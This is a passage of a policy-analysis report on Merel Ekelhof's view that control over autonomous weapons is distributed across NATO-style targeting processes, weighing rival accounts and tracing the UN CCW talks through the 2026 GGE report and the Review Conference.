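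Ekelhof's post does not answer this question directly, and her proposal to examine the military organisation as a whole makes it more pressing. One possible answer, which is not hers, is that a distributed process can still assign decisions to identifiable people. In NATO's process, the joint force commander approves the targets, and someone holds the authority to engage each of them. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, recommends that states do this systematically by specifying what the humans in the process are there to achieve and assigning those roles to specific people or groups throughout a system's life.

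Such records would help investigators establish who approved what, and on what information. If several people had each made a small, honest mistake, the records would not make any of them criminally liable. Armed forces already face this problem without autonomous weapons, and the idea of distributed control makes the problem easier to see but does not solve it.

### Accepted practice may be bad practice

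The most difficult objection is to the word *accepted* in the first premise. Ekelhof infers from a routine mission that people who apply the usual standard look for human control in the wrong place, but someone could equally infer that the mission has too little human control.

Scholars have used her research in this way, accepting her facts but drawing nearly the opposite lesson from them. Huelss (2019), in *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force*, cites her 2018 work as evidence that human control is "deeply compromised and distributed" in contemporary weapons. Bode and Huelss (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, cite her 2019 article when they question how meaningful human control is even in a fighter jet.

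Huelss and Bode argue that military routines create standards without anyone debating them. Huelss calls these standards *procedural norms*. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado during the Iraq war. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry cleared the crew because it had followed procedure. Huelss concludes that the procedure had come to define how much human control was acceptable. Bode finds the same pattern in air defence, in loitering munitions (weapons that circle an area before they attack) and in decision-support systems. She argues that states have accepted less human control in small steps over decades, and that policymakers should choose the standard openly.

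Ekelhof's reason for starting from military practice is that it has shaped operations for decades, and new rules based on a misunderstanding of it could weaken existing law. That is a good reason to study the practice before regulating it, but not a reason to approve of it.

A stronger defence, which is not in the post, is that the operators in both cases had a small role, but the F-16 strike involved much more human judgement beforehand. The Patriot crew's minute was almost all the human thought that went into the decision to fire at that aircraft, while the compound in the F-16 case had already gone through analysis, vetting and legal review. A weak operator therefore does not prove that control was weak overall. But this defence works only if the earlier review was good enough, and Bode and her co-authors are right that military practice cannot settle whether it was. The threshold has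 to come from somewhere else, such as the law or an ethical argument about what people owe to those they attack.

### Rival accounts

Several other writers have tried to supply what Ekelhof leaves out. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human control should catch the weapon's failures, ensure that someone can be held criminally responsible, and keep decisions about life and death with moral agents. They propose that, by default, a person should select each target or choose among options that a program suggests. Under their proposal, states could agree on exceptions that depend on the mission, the surroundings and the weapon.

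They keep part of the operational view. For deliberate targeting, they would let a machine carry out the plan if an operator confirms that no change affects the attack's lawfulness. But they reject "boxed autonomy", in which planners set limits and the weapon acts within them, unless the limits on space and time are tight enough that the choice of target can still be traced to a person. The F-16 pilot would struggle to meet even the lighter requirement of confirmation, because a pilot above thick cloud cannot check the compound for changes, and someone else would have to watch it.

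Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, stays closer to Ekelhof. Kwik draws five elements (awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability) from proposals published between 2013 and 2021 and arranges them in the order of the targeting process. Unlike Ekelhof, who treats control as distributed, Kwik centres it on the "deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon. The deployer's strongest form of control is the choice not to use it, followed by limits on the targets, the area and the time, and sometimes a link through which an operator can intervene. This focus on the deployer gives investigators a person to start with, but it places a heavy burden on someone who depends on intelligence from other people. Kwik's dissertation, *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies* (2024), turns the approach into flowcharts for commanders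 and covers the duty to cancel or suspend an attack.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven extend control back to the weapon's design. On their account, a system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and their own responsibility for it. Combining this with Ekelhof's account can lead to the very permissive position that even a fully autonomous weapon may be under meaningful human control if good design and military planning both constrain it. That position is least convincing for a ground robot among moving people, because the plan may be out of date within minutes.

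### Three strikes, two tests

The differences become clearer when the case changes. The comparison below, which is this report's own, uses two tests. The first is Article 36's, applied to the operator at the moment of use. The second is a simple version of distributed control that Ekelhof does not herself formulate: for every critical decision, some person must have had both the information and the authority to make it.

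| Strike | Operator test | Distributed test |
|---|---|---|
| The original F-16 mission | Disputed; the pilot passes if a good briefing counts as awareness | Passes if staff vetted the compound properly |
| The same mission, but civilians arrive unseen | Still disputed, since the pilot knows and does the same things | Fails unless someone was watching and could stop the attack |
| A weapon searches an approved area for targets | Fails unless a person knowingly approves each attack | Depends on whether approving an area and a type of target is enough |

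The second strike provides the strongest case for Ekelhof's approach. Suppose that several families take shelter in the compound an hour before the bomb falls. The attack is now much more dangerous, but the operator test gives the same result because the pilot cannot see them and nothing in the cockpit has changed. Under the distributed test, the result depends on whether someone had the task of deciding if the attack was still lawful at the time of release, which the original plan may have left to nobody. The process passes if a drone crew or an intelligence cell had that task and could reach the pilot, even if they made an honest mistake. If nobody had it, the process fails. The attack might still be legal if no further check was feasible, but planners would have a clear gap to fix.

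The third strike is harder for Ekelhof. Bode notes that when an operator launches a loitering munition, its precise target is still unclear. The anti-personnel models in Bode's research can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. Staff have approved an area and a category of target, but no person has decided to attack a specific radar, beside a specific building, at a specific time.

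If approving the category of target is enough, the distributed test would permit almost any autonomous weapon that a competent staff had sent on a planned mission. If a person must choose each object, the weapon fails the test, and Ekelhof's approach leads to much the same result as Article 36's. A middle position would let planners choose the category when the area is small, the flight is short and there are no civilians, as in parts of the open sea. Ekelhof's post is compatible with all three positions.

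## What Ekelhof brought to the UN talks

Ekelhof brought the argument to the UN talks through UNIDIR, where she led the research on AI and autonomy in early 2020. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which states decided to set up in 2016 according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, had recently produced eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. They included one on "human-machine interaction", which states had accepted without agreeing what it required an armed force to do.

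### Three questions in Rio de Janeiro

On 20 February 2020 the Brazilian government brought diplomats, officers, campaigners and academics to its Naval War College to prepare for that year's GGE meetings. FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a volume from a foundation attached to Brazil's foreign ministry, contains the speeches. Ekelhof spoke in the opening session, just before the GGE's chair, and put three questions to the audience:

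1. *Control to what end?* Most states argue that human involvement should ensure compliance with existing law, but some want it to satisfy moral and ethical standards as well.
2. *Control over what?* Speakers variously mean the weapon, its critical functions, its whole life cycle, each attack, the targeting process or the final decision to use force.
3. *Control by whom?* The usual answer is the operator. Ekelhof called this focus potentially problematic, because people at several levels of command exercise different forms of control at different times.

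Suppose an armed force wants to launch a weapon that circles over a valley for two hours, searching for mobile radars. Different answers lead to different rules:

| Question | One answer, and its rule | Another answer, and its rule |
|---|---|---|
| To what end? | Obeying existing law: the weapon may choose among radars as long as each attack is lawful | A higher moral standard: a person must make any decision that may kill, even if a machine could make it lawfully |
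| Over what? | The targeting process: staff must vet the valley and approve radars as a type of target | Each attack: a person must approve each radar |
| By whom? | The commander, who fixes the area, the time and the targets before launch | The operator, who needs a live link and a chance to refuse |

Two governments could both declare that humans must control this weapon, even if one would let it search for two hours without contact and the other would forbid the mission whenever the enemy might jam the link.

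Ekelhof called it "controversial" whether human control should serve existing law or a higher standard. She took no position herself, but said that states should settle this before they discuss whether they need new regulation. She also declined to choose between an informal guideline, a political declaration and a binding treaty.

A few minutes later, Alessandro Candeas, the Brazilian ambassador who organised the seminar, said that international law "needs higher standards, as Merel just said". Ekelhof's published speech contains no such statement. The organisers had invited speakers to send in their texts afterwards, so she may have put it more strongly on the day. But if the published text matches what she said, Candeas presented her open question as support for the treaty that Brazil wanted.

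### The iceberg

Ekelhof's main UN publication is UNIDIR's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), which she wrote with Giacomo Persi Paoli. It centres on a diagram of an iceberg, with political decisions at the bottom and the use of the weapon, the only part that outsiders usually see, at the top. Notes on one side explain each step's military significance, and notes on the other give the legal considerations.

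Between the politicians and the weapon, the paper distinguishes three levels of command:

- *Strategic* command translates the political aim into military objectives. At the political and strategic level, decision-makers must ask whether the state may use force at all, since the UN Charter forbids force between states except in cases such as self-defence.
- *Operational* command turns those objectives into concrete tasks. Here the legal question is whether the tasks and targets respect the mandate, the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict.
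- *Tactical* command directs the units and weapons that may meet the enemy. Commanders have to apply the same rules to a particular use of force, including military necessity, distinction, proportionality and precautions.

The law of armed conflict applies at all three levels, so the pilot is not the only one responsible for complying with it. The paper also cites a treaty rule that requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders "at the appropriate level".

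Unlike the 2018 article, the paper covers dynamic as well as deliberate targeting, though it still leaves out self-defence. It also says its concepts apply beyond the Western doctrines that supplied the vocabulary, because most major armed forces recognise the three levels. This only partly answers the worry that Ekelhof's evidence is mostly Western, because two armies with the same levels of command can differ greatly in how carefully they vet their targets.

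### Testing the tip of the iceberg

In Rio, Ekelhof announced that UNIDIR would organise table-top exercises, in which experts talk through imaginary missions. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) reports on six regional exercises held between September 2020 and June 2021, with 198 experts from 75 countries.

The experts took a mission through the same steps as the F-16 strike, from *find* to *assess*. For each step they chose among four arrangements:

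- full direct control by a human;
- a human "in the loop", who must approve specific actions;
- a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene;
- a human "off the loop", who does neither.

Engineers judged what was technically feasible, soldiers what was militarily useful, and lawyers what was legal. They did this first in the abstract and then for four scenarios, all set in a land war between two states. The scenarios varied in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether people were inside, whether its location was known, and how much danger civilians faced.

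The experts did not reach consensus, but few chose either extreme. They were most willing to accept autonomy in finding and tracking a target. On average they wanted the strictest control at the *engage* step, except when the location was known and civilians faced little or no risk. In that case, opinion split almost evenly across all four options. At the *target* step, where someone makes the final legal checks, lawyers leaned towards full direct control if civilians were at high risk, while engineers and soldiers would also accept a machine that needed human approval.

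UNIDIR used the scores to start discussion and did not intend them as statistics, so they show only roughly where opinion lay. The experts thought that the right amount of autonomy at one step depends on how much there is at the steps before and after it, which clearly supports Ekelhof. But the lawyers also insisted that someone must check that an attack is still lawful when it is delivered, and that planning could not replace this check.

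The exercises could not test her larger claim. After a pilot session, the organisers limited them to the execution of the mission, to leave more time for detailed discussion. They also excluded software that helps staff plan, the technology Ekelhof thought diplomats were overlooking. UNIDIR was preparing further exercises on the earlier phases in 2021.

Ekelhof played a limited part in the exercises. She announced them, and Persi Paoli and colleagues credit her and Persi Paoli with the iceberg framework behind them. But she had moved to the Pentagon by the time the exercises began, and other people produced the findings. She kept her interest in practical procedure there, judging by the title of her Lieber Institute post on responsible AI, "Translating AI Ethical Principles into Practice".

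### Influence or parallel thinking?

UNIDIR's exercises are the best evidence that Ekelhof influenced the talks. They presented her way of dividing up an attack to experts from 75 countries, some of them nominated by governments. The invitation to Rio and Candeas's remark show that diplomats also listened to her directly.

Two working papers that Brazil submitted to the GGE in August 2020, both reprinted by FUNAG, suggest that listening had limited effect. Neither cites Ekelhof. One credits the Rio seminar with the point that "shared military doctrines" and codes of conduct can supplement legal texts. The other places military doctrine outside the GGE's mandate and proposes to concentrate on the operation of the weapon itself, which is close to the narrow focus Ekelhof had criticised six months earlier.

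Several other documents contain arguments similar to hers, but the dates give little reason to credit her for them. In 2018, the same year as her article on NATO targeting and her blog post, Britain submitted a paper on human control across weapon development and targeting cycles. Australia described its layered "system of control" in 2019. Both governments described procedures that their armed forces already had, and Roorda had published a similar argument about NATO in 2015.

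The American position is older still. At the Rio seminar, Amanda Wall, a State Department lawyer, argued that the phrase "human control" oversimplifies the problem. She said that states cannot agree on its meaning, that control works differently in each weapon, and that it is only one means of obeying the law. Wall wanted machines to carry out the *intent* of commanders and operators, and pointed out that someone who pushes a button by reflex exercises control but no judgement. Her argument sounds a lot like Ekelhof's F-16 case, but she drew on an American working paper of August 2018 and a Pentagon directive of 2012, which came out before Ekelhof entered the debate.

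Wall added that even an attack on an approved target can be "unintended" if circumstances change so much between approval and engagement that the official who approved it would no longer want it. In the F-16 case, by that standard, a bomb that kills families who have just taken shelter in an approved compound has not carried out the commander's intent.

Under guiding principle (c), from 2019, human-machine interaction may take place at "various stages of the life cycle of a weapon". Ekelhof's work was in print by then, so she could have influenced the wording, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that she did. The ideas also differ slightly, because a weapon's life cycle runs from its design to its use and leaves out some decisions in the targeting process. For example, it does not include the choice of a refinery as a target, which staff may make before anyone has chosen a weapon.

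The same caution applies to a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross. As Brazil's paper summarises it, the report divides human control into limits on the weapon's parameters, limits on its environment, and arrangements for people to work with it. It also covers how to apply these measures from research and procurement through to deployment. Its analysis, too, starts with the weapon and leads to the view that an operator's last-minute decision is not enough.

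### What states agreed in 2026

From 2024 to 2026, the GGE tried to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to its mandate as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording left open whether the instrument would be binding. Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the work.

The draft of 18 December 2025, published as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (LAWS are "lethal autonomous weapon systems"), combines measures from the whole process with limits on the attack itself:

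| Measure in the draft | When people act | Which view it fits |
|---|---|---|
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" across the weapon's life cycle | From development to use | Mostly the whole-process view, though it follows the weapon |
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations | Planning and use | The whole-process view |
| Testing, training and steps against automation bias | Mostly before use | The whole-process view |
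| Limits on target types, area, duration and number of engagements | Set beforehand, in force during the attack | Both |
| No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | During the mission | Control in use |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism such as self-destruction | During the attack | Control in use, but only if a person has to trigger it |

The draft did not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon that destroys itself after two hours could satisfy the draft's last measure even if nobody was watching the area where it was operating.

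States changed the text before adopting it by consensus on 4 September 2026. During the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged them to apply "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The adopted report instead requires "control and human judgment", according to the chair's presentation in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. With that word order, a government could argue that only the judgment has to be human. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced through deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) reported that wording on human control had disappeared.

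Türkiye read the phrase narrowly even before states adopted the report. In another United Nations transcript, its delegate says that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It is fair to ask whether states reached "Consensus Without Agreement", as the subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) puts it.

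The chair also clarified a passage important to Ekelhof's argument, in which the report's description of autonomous weapons distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a category. In the chair's reading, a specific group consists of targets that the people "planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they approve only a category, and the machine finds the objects that belong to it, the weapon still counts as autonomous. Planners' decisions therefore count, as Ekelhof wanted, but approving "radars in this valley" does not make the selection of a particular radar a human decision. The clarification settles only which weapons the report describes, and states may still disagree about what to do with them.

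From Ekelhof's point of view, the December draft's largest omission is decision-support systems. The draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, so it excludes software like Maven, which proposes targets for people to approve.

### A mandate without the word "negotiate"

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the September report incomplete but good enough to begin treaty negotiations, and more than 70 states supported using the GGE's work for that purpose. The decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the conference did not produce a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

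Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the final night. A majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning, the proposal was only to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains open. Løvold favours binding rules and blames the United States as well as Russia, but the agreed wording supports the article's central complaint, since any one state can still block a treaty. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

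### An argument that both sides can use

A government that opposes a treaty can find support in Ekelhof's account. If commanders, lawyers and analysts already exercise control throughout the targeting process, and existing law binds all of them, a new rule about the operator may look unnecessary. Russia took a similar line in September 2026, when it called human control important but wanted each state to decide its form. But outsiders can hardly check control that each armed force defines for itself, mostly in secret.

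A government that wants a treaty can start from the same facts and argue that, if many people make the critical decisions, the law should define each person's duties to civilians, beginning long before launch. The ICRC (2026) has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objectives that are military by nature. Such rules would limit what planners may put on the target list as well as what the weapon may do. Ekelhof's description of targeting is compatible with both the Russian statement and the ICRC's proposal, though neither depends on it.

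Ekelhof has warned that new rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law. If a treaty required only that a human make the final decision to attack, a pilot who released a bomb on a computer's cue would comply, even if staff had barely checked the target. The existing duty to take precautions requires more, because it covers those who plan an attack. But a government could cite the newer, more specific rule to claim that it had done enough.

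That is a reason to draft a treaty carefully, but only a weak reason not to have one. States can specify in a new agreement that their existing duties still apply. The December 2025 draft largely did this by stating that the law of armed conflict "applies fully" to developing and using autonomous weapons.
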